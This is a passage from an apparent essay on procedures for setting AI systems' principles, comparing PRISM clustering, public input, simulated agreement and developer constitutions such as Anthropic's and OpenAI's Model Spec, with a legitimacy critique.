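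Principles from PRISM have a different problem. Software ranks them by how similar the statements in each group are, which the researchers treat as a rough sign of consensus. A concern that four relatives expressed in almost the same sentence could therefore outrank one that hundreds of people expressed in different ways. An organised campaign could exploit this by asking its supporters to copy a statement.

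Bell and colleagues stress that the method produces only candidate constitutions and that its scores are not votes. They want the people affected to discuss and ratify the principles before a developer uses them, but they do not provide a way to do this. The participants who preferred the new constitution were choosing between two lists, so their preference does not show that they would agree to live under it.

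*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a continuing public process for writing and revising the constitution of a "sovereign" model. In computer simulations, the process withstood a considerable number of bad-faith participants, depending on how many others acted in good faith. This is useful evidence about sabotage, but it does not address the harder case in which the family and the congregation both act in good faith and still want different things.

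### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | Bias towards the powerful | Room for particular goods | Agreement reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the veil in steps | Low for general rules, higher for local decisions | Moderate, if people can defend them with widely acceptable reasons | Hypothetical, unless real people approve the rules | High |
| Fair treatment of claims | Depends on who takes part and how well they can argue | High | Real if those affected take part and settle their differences | High |
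| Simulated agreement | High if the stronger side can walk away, lower with impartial deliberation | Depends on what the system knows about people | Simulated | Low for each decision |
| Public proposals and votes | Favours organised groups and majorities | High for proposals, lower for results | Support from most voters | Moderate |
| Principles from reasons and values | Favours people represented in the data and whoever designs the scoring | Low | None until people ratify the result | Low |

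These ratings are rough, since no experiment has compared all five procedures on the same problem. They suggest that a cheap procedure usually saves money by leaving out the people who could object. Leaving them out may be reasonable when the decision is about an AI system's writing style, where mistakes are easy to correct, but it is much riskier when the decision is about graves, because nobody can put back a tree that has stood over the graves for 50 years.

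Hiding people's positions protects against self-interest more reliably than any procedure that lets them keep their identities. Counting people's stated values equally is not enough, because those values may reflect an unjust society. Public input is better at revealing what people could lose. A procedure could use it for that purpose and still require general rules that protect people who lose the vote.

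### How developers set principles

The harvesting research is still the clearest public example of an AI developer using a veil. Google DeepMind (2023) presented it as research on fair principles and noted that people had also used veils to reach agreement on issues such as sentencing and taxation. The work is a proof of concept and a long way from setting the rules of a released model. Other developers may have tried similar exercises privately.

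Leading developers' published methods rely heavily on written principles. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and Levine and colleagues cite a 2026 version credited to five named authors and the company. In the original form of constitutional training, a model uses the constitution to criticise and revise its own answers, then learns from the revisions. Further training is guided by AI-generated judgments based on the constitution.

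OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cites *Collective alignment*, a 2025 exercise by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues on public input to the Model Spec. Public input can reveal concerns that a company's staff have missed, but it gives the public control only if the company has to act on it.

Written principles let outsiders see and criticise what a developer is aiming for, which is harder with a large collection of individual preference judgments. But principles can still go wrong when the system does not know who is speaking. Edelman and colleagues give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. A rule against slurs may be sensible, but applying it well requires knowing who the speaker is and what the word means within their group.

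In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, summarised by the research lab MINT (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to give an AI's controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree about morality. This is a demanding standard, since laws also bind people who reasonably disagree with them. But citizens can challenge a law in court or vote out the legislators who passed it. The family with the graves may not be a customer of the company whose AI its neighbours use, and has no comparable way to change that AI's principles.
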